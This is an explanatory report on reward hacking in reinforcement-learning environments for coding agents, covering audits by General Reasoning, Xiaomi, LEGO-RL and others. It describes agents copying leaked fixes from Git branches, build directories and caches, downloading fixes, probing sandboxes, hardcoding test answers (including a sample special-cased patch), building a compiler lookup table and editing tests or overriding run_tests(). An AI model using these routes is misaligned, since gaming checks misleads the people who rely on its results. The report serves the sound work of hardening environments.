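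Such a list can include only the copies of the code that its builder knows about. The final refusal covers unknown websites, but an unlisted fork on an approved server could still get through. Rules can also be too strict, and some of General Reasoning's anti-cheating checks blocked honest work and needed correcting. Zarov and colleagues do not report how many fixes were downloaded after the new network rules took effect, so it is unclear how well the rules work.

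The proxy runs outside the sandbox because the agents have administrator rights inside it and could alter almost any file there. In 25 environments, some agents probed the platform instead of working on the task, but Zarov and colleagues found no case of an agent obtaining credentials.

### How far the findings reach

General Reasoning has a commercial interest in the subject. Its platform for hosting environments, OpenReward, had more than 330 in its catalogue when the public beta opened in 2026, according to AI Engineer's company profile, *General Reasoning*. The company also plans to release hardened versions of popular public environments, which are worth more if the originals are faulty. But most of the environments in the audit were its own, so it was publishing a long list of its own mistakes.

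The findings about the containers are easier to trust than those about the agents' behaviour. Anyone with the same image can check in seconds, without running a model, whether it contains later commits. The OpenSWE network result depends on General Reasoning's logs and on how its auditors classified each session. Another team could repeat the experiment, but its model might behave differently.

The number of fixes also doesn't measure how often agents used a flaw. General Reasoning may have fixed one environment because a reviewer noticed a leak that no agent had used, and another because agents exploited a leak in hundreds of sessions. Each counts as one repository in the totals. Calculating an exploitation rate requires the number of sessions in which agents used the shortcut and the number in which they could have. For the public coding sets, the appendix gives both numbers only for the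 66 OpenSWE sessions.

The audit may also have missed flaws. The model trained on 30,509 distinct tasks out of about 2.2 million, so no agent looked for weaknesses in most tasks. The audit is more likely to have missed weak tests than a leak that affects every environment in a set.

All the behavioural evidence comes from one model in an unusual set-up, with teams of up to nine agents and sessions that could last just over five hours by the end of training. A team has more chances to find a leaked fix than a single agent does, so the rates for these teams may be higher than for a single agent with less time.

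The model may also have had the habit before reinforcement learning began. Zarov and colleagues first trained it to imitate 38,374 examples from GLM-5.2, another company's model. If GLM-5.2 tended to search the history or download fixes, Avalon-M1-Mini could have learned this from the examples. The audit shows that such behaviour earned reward during reinforcement learning, but not how much of it the model learned then and how much it had already copied.

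## Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 environments and the answers left in cached files

The electronics company Xiaomi took unusual care to keep its coding agents from finding existing fixes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash, by reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks that was 68% coding. The company cleaned the containers, cut off the network and had an agent search for ways to cheat, but General Reasoning still found answers in a set of Xiaomi's coding tasks.

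Xiaomi took these steps because its models tended to reward hack in early experiments. In one task, the agent had to repair a bug that broke pytest's imports on Windows. It installed the newer pytest 5.4.3 to check whether someone had already fixed the bug, then read the repaired source. In other tasks, agents downloaded a single up-to-date file from the astronomy library Astropy, cloned the latest version of the plotting library Matplotlib, and read the change history of a ticket for the web framework Django. Each example comes from a single rollout, so the examples don't show how often this happened.

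These agents all got the fix over the network, so disconnecting the container would have stopped them. But that doesn't help if the fix is already on the container's disk.

### How building a project leaves a copy of the fix

Xiaomi validates its tasks in the usual way, by running the tests with and without the reference fix. It also checks that the results stay the same over eight reruns, to catch tests that pass or fail at random. But this validation requires building and running the repaired code, and programming tools save copies of what they build and run.

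Suppose the builder of the spanlib container finishes validation and runs `git reset --hard`. This restores parser.py because Git tracks that file, but it leaves the build products, which are normally untracked. Most projects list build products in a .gitignore file, so `git status` doesn't show them, and Git's command for deleting untracked files skips them unless the builder adds an option. The repository can therefore look clean while a subfolder still contains the repaired parser.

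| Leftover | How the fix gets there | How an agent could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Build directory, such as `build/lib` | The build copies the source files there before packaging them | Copy the file back into the project |
| Installed copy | A normal installation puts the project in Python's package folder | Read it or copy it |
| Wheel | The build packs the project into this zip archive | Unpack it |
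| Conda cache | Conda, a package manager, keeps copies of packages it has installed | Read the cached source |
| Compiled bytecode | Python saves a compiled version of each module it imports | Disassemble it |
| Logs and leftover patches | Validation writes them to disk | Read the test results or the fix itself |

Bytecode is the least convenient of these for the agent, though Python includes a tool that prints its instructions in readable form. It may also disappear quickly, because Python normally checks the source file's size and modification time against those it recorded when compiling. Importing the restored parser.py would therefore overwrite the bytecode from the repaired version. Compiled tests can last longer. If the hidden tests are in a new file and the builder deletes only that file, pytest's compiled copy can stay on disk, with no source file left to trigger a recompile.

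The builder can't delete every cache, because a container without network access needs its saved dependencies. If spanlib relies on a date library, the cleanup has to delete spanlib's cached package and keep the date library's. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a selective cleanup like this, which covers caches outside the repository but keeps the third-party packages needed to rebuild offline.

A builder could avoid most of these leftovers by validating in a throwaway copy of the container, so that the image the agent receives has never contained the repaired code. The builder would still have to check separately for a newer release of spanlib that the build script had installed as a dependency of something else.

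### Copying from build directories and spare source trees

The best evidence of agents using such leftovers comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei. In *MACO-RL*, they trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on a mix of coding, terminal and office tasks. In CodeWorld, one of their coding sets, the agent has to write a feature spanning several files from a requirements document.

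In one CodeWorld task, the agent found a finished implementation in `build/lib` and copied it into the directory where it was supposed to write its own. This takes almost no understanding of the code, unlike reading a fix in a commit and adapting it.

The shortcut took more work in a case from FeatureBench, a benchmark of similar tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for evaluation. The container held a second copy of the project's source in a parallel directory. The agent recovered the target code from there and dealt with the resulting import errors, so it did some real debugging but didn't write the feature itself. Agents also recovered code from wheels and Conda caches.

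In one early training run, the agents exploited exposed implementations in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of the rollouts that earned a reward. Since the rewarded rollouts that used the shortcut can't exceed 12.33% of the total, at most about 29% of all rollouts earned a reward, and at most about 16% earned one without the shortcut.

The share of rewarded rollouts that were tainted matters more for training. It was more than two in five, compared with one in eight among all rollouts.

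CodeWorld also had many very hard tasks, where a leak has the most influence. Zhang and colleagues screened the set with another Qwen model, which failed 2,566 of the 3,104 usable tasks in all eight attempts.

Their method for choosing tasks could then increase the effect. It gives most of the sampling to tasks that the model has solved at least once, and within that group it weights a task with recent success rate *p* by

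w = exp(−(p − 0.25)² / (2 × 0.25²)).

The weight is highest when two of the eight rollouts succeed, and about 90 times lower when all eight do. This is a sensible way to practise half-learned skills, but it would also give the model more opportunities to copy, because a task that two rollouts passed by copying from `build/lib` gets the same weight as one that two rollouts solved properly. This is an inference from the formula. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the early run used this method, or measure how it affected copying.

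Xiaomi then removed the build products, the installed copies of the target projects, the parallel source directories and the history that exposed fixes. The 12.33% figure is from before this cleanup. Xiaomi doesn't report how often agents found an answer afterward, so we can't tell how well the cleanup worked.

### Xiaomi's cleanup and its hack agent

Xiaomi's cleanup was similar but somewhat more extensive. The company removed build logs, the grader's output, leftover patches, and binaries and bytecode generated by the project. It kept the Git history up to the base commit and removed later commits and the references to them. It also isolated the containers from the network so that agents couldn't fetch the fix or install another version of the package, and it told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions.

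Before reinforcement learning, the company also trained MiMo on corrected versions of the model's own early cheating. In each example, the model recognises the faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues from the task description. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that adding these examples improved the model's alignment, but does not give the rate of cheating before and after.

Xiaomi then used the hack agent to find remaining leaks and other weaknesses in the prepared environments. Xiaomi gave it examples from the early experiments, including solutions recovered from cached files and from preinstalled copies of the target project. The agent checked these known routes and searched for new ones, finding many that the team had not seen in training and that the cleanup had missed.

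The team closed those routes and ran the agent again, and it found more. They repeated this until the agent couldn't find a successful exploit in any environment. Xiaomi's engineers already knew about Git history, caches and installed copies, but their cleanup still left many routes open. A builder who only works through a list of known leaks will probably miss some too.

Xiaomi expected the models to find more shortcuts during training, so it regularly audited their rollouts. For many coding tasks, a second model also graded the rollouts as they came in. This grader could inspect the repository, the submitted patches and the test results for all attempts at a task. If it confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked or external answer, it changed the reward to 0.

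The correction affects the other rollouts too. Xiaomi's method compares each reward with the average for the same task, and a rollout above the average becomes more likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at issue 212 pass, two of them by copying the fix. Without the correction, the average is 0.25, so all four passing attempts score 0.75 above it. With the correction, the average falls to 0.125. The two honest attempts are now 0.875 above it, while the copied ones are 0.125 below. (Xiaomi then adjusts these values for the quality of the solution.)

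If every success came from copying, all 16 rewards would become 0 and the model would learn nothing from the task. This keeps the model from learning to copy in the worst case for a leak, when the task is too hard to solve honestly, but only if the grader detects the copying.

### What the 2% figure counts

*MiMo-V2.6* reports confirmed hacking in fewer than 2% of rollouts throughout training for both models. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, or 25,088 rollouts, so 2% would be about 500 rollouts per step.

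The true share could be higher because the figure covers only confirmed cases. If an agent copied from a cached file and the grader didn't detect it, the run would count as a legitimate success. Training also used the uncorrected result whenever the grader's output was unusable.

The grader compared attempts only on tasks where some passed and some failed, and Xiaomi normally dropped tasks that all 16 attempts passed. The grader could therefore miss a leak so easy that every attempt used it. Such a leak would do little harm to the model, since those attempts wouldn't be used for training, but the environment would still be faulty.

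The choice of denominator also makes the figure look smaller. Some rollouts come from tasks such as website design, which have no published fix to copy. If Xiaomi divided by all rollouts, the share for repository repairs would be higher than the overall share. The share among successful attempts would be higher still. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe, it was about three and a half times the share among all attempts.

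Even with these reservations, 2% is far below the 12.33% in CodeWorld. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and detection methods differ, but it suggests that Xiaomi's safeguards helped. It is harder to tell how much the clean containers contributed, because the grader also took away the reward for confirmed copying, which would discourage the model from copying even in a container that still had leaks. The low rate in this run therefore doesn't show that the environments would be safe to train on without the grader.

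### The leaks in the released tasks

Xiaomi released some of its environments for others to use, including about 3,000 software engineering tasks. The company describes these tasks as high-quality and grades them with executable tests.

In General Reasoning's wider audit, Zarov and colleagues found the implementation still on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, or 19%. They don't name the release, but it is probably Xiaomi's set of 3,000 tasks, since 2,698 would round to that number. In those 519 tasks, an agent could list the branches and print the relevant file from the main one, without searching any caches.

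The count covers only the main branch, so it would miss any task whose fix is reachable only from a tag or another branch. *MiMo-V2.6* gives no leak rate for the released tasks to compare with this figure. Even 19% is too high for a set whose builder meant to remove every later commit.

The answer was on the main branch in only a fifth of the tasks, possibly because of how Xiaomi made some of them. Many came from pull requests, where the fix is newer than the base commit, so removing later commits should remove it. Others came from features that already existed in a codebase. An agent chose a feature and specified its behaviour for another agent to implement.

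The builder of such a task presumably has to remove the feature from the code. If the builder does this on a new branch, the main branch still has the original. The answer is then older than the starting point, as in SWE-smith, so a rule that keeps everything up to the base commit would keep the answer too. This would fit the wording of Zarov and colleagues, who found an "implementation" in the MiMo tasks but an "upstream fix" in SWE-Gym. It is a guess, because they don't say how Xiaomi made the 519 tasks. Comparing the affected tasks with their origins would settle it.

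None of this shows that Xiaomi's large models trained on leaking tasks, because nobody has established that they trained on the released set. Their training set seems to have been larger. At 1,568 tasks per step, 68% of them coding, the 30 steps in Xiaomi's training timeline would use about 32,000 coding tasks. Some of these were programming-contest problems, which have no repository, and some tasks may have come up more than once. But if the 3,000 released tasks were the whole coding set, each would have come up about ten times.

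Xiaomi used the released coding tasks to train a small model with 9 billion parameters. Afterward, its scores rose by 5.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 8.3 points on a small version of Xiaomi's own coding benchmark.

The company's own benchmark follows the same distribution as the released training tasks. A model usually improves most on tasks like those it was trained on, so the larger gain there is unsurprising. But if the benchmark has the same leak, some of the gain could come from learning where to find the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* gives the 2% figure for the two large models but no comparable figure for the small one. Rerunning the small model on cleaned copies of the benchmark's tasks would show whether its gain depends on leaks.

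### How a hack agent could miss a shared leak

An agent that had searched hundreds of containers for leaks should have noticed an answer on the main branch. Neither Xiaomi nor General Reasoning explains why the answer was still there, so what follows is inference.

The simplest explanation is that the hack agent never saw the released images. Xiaomi says it screened the environments before its main training run. If it packaged the public tasks separately or rebuilt their containers afterwards, it could have reintroduced the leak, as rebuilding SWE-PolyBench's images does. This would also explain how such a simple leak was missed, since an agent that could find answers in obscure caches would probably have listed the branches.

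If the agent did examine these images, its mistakes must have had a common cause. If it overlooked a particular leak in nine containers out of ten, and each miss were independent, the chance of overlooking it in every one of 100 containers would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A leak in every container should therefore be easier to find than a leak in only one, because one discovery can lead the builder to fix the rest.

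The misses aren't independent, though, when the same model searches every container with the same instructions and permissions. If its instructions direct it towards caches, it may neglect branches everywhere. If it classifies reading the main branch as normal development work, it won't report that as an exploit in any container. More containers then add very little protection.

Repeated screening has a related weakness. Each round removes only the leaks that the screening agent can find, so any that remain are ones it tends to miss. Xiaomi stopped when the agent had no successful exploit in any environment, but the containers could still hold leaks that a different model would find.

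A plain search program would be a useful second check because it doesn't depend on what an agent tries. The builder already has the reference fix, so the program can search for its distinctive lines in every file and archive on the disk and every object in Git's database. For spanlib, it would find the repaired code in `build/lib`, in a wheel or on the main branch. Recognising compiled code would take extra work, and the program would miss later versions where someone had rewritten the fix. But it could check every released container for exact copies, like the one in `build/lib`, without running a model.

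## Tests too weak to reject special-cased solutions

Even when a container has no trace of the reference fix, a wrong solution can earn the reward because the tests cover only a few inputs. An agent can special-case those inputs and leave the bug in place for all others. Weak tests also pass incomplete repairs made in good faith.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A test suite can pass a wrong solution, which is a false positive, or fail a correct one, which is a false negative. Storing the answer to spanlib's one tested input would produce a false positive. In code, the patch could look like this:

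```python
KNOWN = {"1h 30m": 5400}

def parse_span(text):
    if text in KNOWN:
        return KNOWN[text]
    return old_parse_span(text)  # still stops at the space
```

The patch passes the older tests as well as the hidden one, since every other input still goes to the old code.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, contrasts false positives like this with random reward noise, which tends to average out. A weak test's error doesn't, because the test accepts the same wrong program every time.

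False negatives often do less damage than false positives, because a task on which every rollout scores 0 gives the model no training signal. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites experiments in which false negatives mainly delayed learning, while false positives could stall it or make it collapse.

A test that rejects correct solutions can also teach a shortcut if some attempts happen to pass it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe a pandas task whose issue asks for a warning without specifying the wording, but whose hidden test requires the exact sentence from the original fix. In one group of eight rollouts, every agent added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original sentence passed. Four of the others failed only that test. The training update therefore favoured reproducing the original text over doing what the issue asked.

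### Why tests from a pull request are weak

Spanlib's maintainer tested only her own fix, which is typical. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) points out that developers write pull request tests to validate a specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. OpenAI uses this to explain why some tests are too strict, but it also explains why some are too weak.

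*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where agents submitted 25 wrong patches that passed because the tests tried only text passwords. Rajan found two tasks where the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue could earn the full reward.

Tests that accept special-cased solutions pass validation because validation runs them only on the broken code and the reference fix, so builders who reuse this procedure reproduce the weakness.

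### Counts of wrong passes since 2024

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that GPT-4 wrote with the SWE-agent harness and that passed all their SWE-bench tests. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the reference fix and concluded that 78 (31.08%) passed because of weak tests. Of these, 37 were incomplete, 32 were incorrect and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference fix. A patch in a different file can still be correct, so the true number may be somewhat lower.

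In another 32.67% of the patches, the issue or its comments had revealed the solution. Excluding both groups cut the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the first includes 35 solved tasks that the researchers left out when the logs didn't confirm that every test had passed. For the 251 patches alone, the score is 10.9%, and removing only the weak-test passes lowers it to 7.5%.

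Human screening left weak tests in SWE-bench Verified, where 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches were incorrect or incomplete. The screeners had looked for the opposite error, tests that reject valid solutions.

Later studies ran new tests instead of relying on people to read patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues first write tests for the code a patch affects. They then generate plausible wrong patches that pass all the existing tests, and write more tests to reject them. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the strengthened tests reject a fifth of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified.

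In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write new tests for each passing run, aimed at requirements the patch may have missed. These tests reject 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) by frontier models on five benchmarks. The builders of three of those benchmarks had specifically tried to avoid weak tests.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as wrong. On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, *TestJack* rejects 43.5% of passing runs, while Rajan confirms only 12 of 1,344 patches as wrong (0.9%). Rajan counts a patch as wrong only if it behaves differently from the reference on a stated requirement and three model reviews then judge it wrong. The models and runs also differ, but 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) met the first condition, so much of the disagreement may be about which differences are errors.

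### An attacker tries to pass without fixing the bug

Rajan's main experiment examines whether a model trying to cheat can get a wrong patch past the tests. The first version appeared in June 2026, and a November revision corrected several results.

The experiment covers 49 Astropy and Django tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 receives the issue, the tests that should change from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It proposes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the issue, and Rajan runs the ones the model is confident in.

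A passing patch may be correct, so Rajan compares it with the reference fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan calls a task hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the reference. The June version lacked this check and reported that 14 of the 49 tasks, or 28.6%, were hackable. In three of those, the attacker had written the reference fix, so the corrected figure is 11 tasks, or 22.4%.

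One of the wrong patches returns the literal text `memoryview` for any memoryview object, whatever data it contains. Another configures a secure database connection only when the certificate has the file name used in the test. An Astropy patch inspects the call stack and applies the fix only if it finds the name of a test.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
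| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests are the same in every row, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last column is stricter because a patch that differs from the reference on some unmentioned input may still be a valid solution. Even in the last row, the attacker knows more than an agent in training would, since it can read tests that are normally hidden from the agent.

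Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym. Of the 16 that gave a usable result, between 2 and 4 were hackable. The exact number is uncertain because the run stored only excerpts of the attacking code, which Rajan couldn't execute again.

Among models on the public leaderboard, the pass rate is 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked than on other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap exists mostly because the hackable tasks are easier to pass, so it isn't good evidence of widespread cheating. When Rajan pooled three attacker runs and compared the hackable tasks with other passable tasks, only a modest difference remained.

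### Wrong fixes in real training data

Rajan checked patches that had already been used to train models. SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on 5,016 rollouts from SWE-smith environments, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that weren't identical to the reference fix and compared their results with the fix's. On a case described in the issue, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference fix.

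Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 60 of the 873 (6.9%) as wrong fixes. A second model gave 56 of those the same label and flagged another 32. The same method labeled 26 of 485 R2E-Gym patches (5.4%) and 9 of 384 in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces (2.3%) as wrong fixes. No person checked these labels.

These rates are much lower than the attack rates, as expected, since nobody had told these agents to cheat. Seven of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces were partial repairs or broke something else. But one SWE-smith patch checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a hard-coded table. Another removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens.

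### A compiler made from stored outputs

Special-casing was far more elaborate in one of General Reasoning's environments, where agents had to write a C compiler. The sandbox contained the training programs by design, and it contained gcc, an existing compiler, because the task's tools needed it for later steps. The agents therefore had access to both the programs used to test their compiler and a compiler that could already handle them.

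Zarov and colleagues expected agents to store answers, so the grader also used altered copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent ran gcc on the training programs and saved the outputs in a table. To look up a program, it removed comments and spacing, replaced every name with the same placeholder, and computed a hash of what was left.

An invented line of C shows why the alterations failed:

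| Version | Code | What the agent's table sees |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `total = price + 4;` | `NAME = NAME + 4 ;` |
| New names and spacing | `x=y+4;` | `NAME = NAME + 4 ;` |
| Deeper rewrite | `x = (y + 0x4);` | `NAME = ( NAME + 0x4 ) ;` |

The table matched 518 of 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, more than four times the best honest score of 289.

General Reasoning then tried deeper rewrites, such as writing numbers in another notation and adding redundant parentheses or empty statements. These raised the table's miss rate from 0% to 98.6%. That would stop this table, but an agent could learn to undo these rewrites too, by converting all numbers to one notation and removing unnecessary parentheses.

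Zarov and colleagues regard generating new programs for each build as the complete fix. The agent can't store the output of a program that doesn't exist yet, so it has to write a compiler that works on new input. The programs still need to vary enough, or the agent could find a pattern in them.

Fresh test cases work well for a compiler because a trusted copy of gcc outside the sandbox can supply the right answer for any new program. They would also work for spanlib, where the grader could generate random durations and compare the submission's results with those of the reference fix. A bug fix in a web framework is harder to test this way because someone has to work out which inputs are valid and whether the reference fix handles them correctly.

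### A graphics driver that always reports failure

An agent doesn't need a table if most tests have the same correct answer. In another General Reasoning environment, the agent has to write a graphics driver that compiles shaders (small programs for drawing images). The correct result was a compilation failure in 93% of the visible compilation tests, so a driver that always reported failure would pass those tests without compiling anything.

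The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and each got about 80% of its score from a constant answer. The constant answer alone was therefore worth roughly 0.6, compared with 0.37 for the best honest driver.

A similar shortcut worked for a WebAssembly interpreter, which runs programs in a compact binary format. Printing "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

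To prevent this, General Reasoning adjusts the scoring so that trivial strategies earn about zero. Where a program has to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, it uses a measure known as Youden's J:

J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

The table compares this with plain accuracy and with the product of the two shares, for a test set where 93% of the inputs are invalid.

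| Strategy | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Accuracy | Product | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reject | 0% | 100% | 93% | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Answer correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the shares stops a program from succeeding by always giving the same answer, but it still rewards guessing. General Reasoning had used a similar product in a cryptography environment. In its simulation, a program that guessed at random scored about 12,200, eight times the score of a partial but genuine implementation.

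A builder can run such trivial programs through the grader before training starts. This check takes little effort and catches serious mistakes, but it wouldn't catch the stored answer in `parse_span`, because that function behaves normally on every input but one.

### Stricter tests can reject correct work

For ordinary bug fixes, the usual remedy is to have a language model write more tests. These tests need checking because many are wrong. Of 105 generated tests that gave Rajan a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. One expected Django's `escape` function, which encodes HTML, to decode it. Adding that test would give a correct repair a reward of 0.

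Running each new test on the reference fix removes such errors, but the test must also fail on the wrong patch. Rajan first used a language model to judge whether it did, and the June version reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired. In the run that Rajan later checked by executing the tests, the judge marked 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but only 1 was. A later pipeline that runs both checks produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data and for all 9 in Open-SWE-Traces. Each test rejects a known wrong fix, but other wrong fixes may still pass.

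*Arctic-SWE* applies generated tests to whole training sets. A model judged the tests too loose in 5,351 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE. An agent then strengthened them, and 91.7% of its revisions were accepted. Another 307 tasks had both loose tests and a reference fix that didn't fully solve the issue. *Arctic-SWE* leaves these out because an inadequate fix passing a new test would be little evidence that the test is correct.

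Human effort doesn't guarantee strong tests either. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was a table of 16 stored answers for the tested queries.

A test that accepts the reference fix can still reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts shows how common this is among difficult tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

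| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require particular implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests check features missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A correct solution that uses another name fails before any test can run. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three issues, but the agent receives only one.

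OpenAI chose tasks that models often fail, so the combined rate of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it corresponds to 82 tasks, so the rate across all 500 is at least 16%.

Overly strict tests may also encourage agents to special-case. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents contest problems along with most of the test cases. In nine problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers in four of those nine, compared with 0.7% of the other 145 problems. Claude Code did so in three of the nine, compared with 2.1% of the others. Nine problems is a small sample, but the result is plausible because an agent may have no honest way to pass when the grader accepts only one arbitrary answer.

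One way to avoid this is to run the tests on other correct solutions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did this for SWE-Gym, using models to write fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference solution. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable. The researchers repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue. For one task, adding one sentence raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

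### Whether stronger tests produce a better model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on different sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks to test how these repairs affect training. Removing or repairing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes raised the model's scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro.

Strengthening weak tests had no clear effect on benchmark scores. On the audited tasks, 26.1% of the distinct passing patches broke something that had worked before. New tests added to 143 tasks caught about a quarter of the wrong passes. Training reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points, but benchmark scores changed by only −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

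The model barely adapted to the new tests. In two runs, it passed them 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than a model trained without them. The benchmark scores also couldn't show whether the model wrote fewer wrong patches, because the benchmarks' own tests are weak.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* replaced the tests more completely, on simpler tasks. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems twice, once with the original tests, about three per problem, and once with about 100 generated tests per problem. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the stronger tests was only 0.20 percentage points better on new problems.

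The weak tests rewarded many solutions with real bugs. Of the solutions that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, 48% were genuinely wrong. But their share didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the evidence fits a model that kept its existing errors, not one that learned to exploit the tests.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that *Arctic-SWE* did find an improvement after strengthening 4,889 tasks. Some of the gain could be chance because *Arctic-SWE* used single runs, but it also strengthened far more tasks than their experiment did.

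The small models in the two controlled experiments may not have been capable of the more elaborate shortcuts. Neither study reports anything like the compiler's lookup table, so the results provide little evidence about models that can build one. A stored answer for "1h 30m" is useless in any other task, unlike the habit of running `git log --all`. But the general strategy of working out what the tests check and handling only that could carry over to other tasks.

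## Test files and graders that the agent can change

A special-cased patch still has to pass the original tests. When the agent and the grader share a container, the agent can instead change the tests, the software that runs them, or the recorded result.

### One container for the work and the grading

Grading takes the least work when the grader shares the agent's container. When the agent on issue 212 stops, its container already has spanlib and the right packages installed, along with the agent's edits. The grader only has to copy in the hidden tests and run them. A second container would need the same set-up and a copy of the agent's edits.

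Some work is hard to move to another machine for grading. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, includes tasks such as configuring a service. The result is the state of the whole machine, so the obvious way to check it is to run the tests on that machine.

An agent with administrator rights could alter almost anything in its container before grading starts. Besides the tests, pytest's configuration and the reward file, it could change the test runner, the language's standard library, a system command or the printed results.

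An agent can edit a test file without cheating, since a developer who repaired parser.py would normally update spanlib's tests too. But even a well-meant edit can change what the grader measures, so the grader has to be protected against well-meant edits as well as cheating.

### LEGO-RL's count of edited tests

The best figures from a real training system come from Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*. Their system, built at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trains models inside existing coding harnesses. They used it to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model separately in OpenHands SDK, Claude Code and OpenCode. During development they found six ways the reward stopped reflecting the agent's work, and measured four of them before adding defences.

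| Failure | Rate before the defences | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the Git history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one commit while the agent works, and restore it for grading |
| The agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold tests until grading, and undo changes to test files |
| The agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Restrict the network with a firewall that the agent can't change |
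| The grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |

The other two failures, which they didn't measure separately, are graders that need the network and repositories that don't build completely.

Editing tests was about as common as reading the history, at least at the top of the ranges. Du and colleagues took their training tasks from OpenSWE, where General Reasoning found the history leak, so they seem to have encountered the same leak.

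The table doesn't show what the ranges span. The low and high ends may come from different harnesses. Other failures varied by harness too, and Du and colleagues excluded 2.4% of OpenHands rollouts from training because of crashes and timeouts, compared with 7.1% of Claude Code rollouts. The ranges could also span different sets of tasks or stages of training. A rise from 2.4% to 19.4% during training would suggest that the model was learning to edit tests, while a gap between harnesses would suggest that the agent's tools and instructions made the difference.

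The 2.5% is a share of inspected tasks, while the other rates are probably shares of rollouts. The table classifies test edits as shortcuts but doesn't show how many turned a failure into a pass. It also gives no rates for the period after the defences.

When a grader applies the reference fix itself, every attempt passes, so the model learns nothing from the task. This does less harm than test edits that only some attempts make.

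LEGO-RL uses one sandbox per trial for both the agent's work and the grading. To guard against test edits, it keeps the hidden tests out of the sandbox until the agent stops, then undoes any changes to test files, adds the hidden tests and runs them. It also mounts its grading tools read-only, which should protect them. The project's own packages are presumably still writable, so an altered one could survive into grading. Du and colleagues say their defences address the failures they observed and don't guarantee protection against others.

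Every environment that runs in a training framework can inherit the framework's way of grading. Du and colleagues compared LEGO-RL with ten other frameworks. They credited two with a partial defence against reward hacking and found none reported for the other eight. This suggests that many teams have to add protection themselves, although Du and colleagues have an interest in the comparison, and a framework may have defences that its documentation doesn't mention.

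### Training a model that can overwrite its tests

LEGO-RL's figures can't show whether training caused the edits, but the environment used in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) can. In an earlier experiment with this kind of loophole, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, trained on 992 medium and hard programming puzzles.

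The environment checked each answer by calling a function named `run_tests()`. It defined that function before running the model's code, so an answer that defined its own `run_tests()` replaced the real one. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it. The answer and the tests ran in the same program, so they were even less separated than if they had only shared a container.

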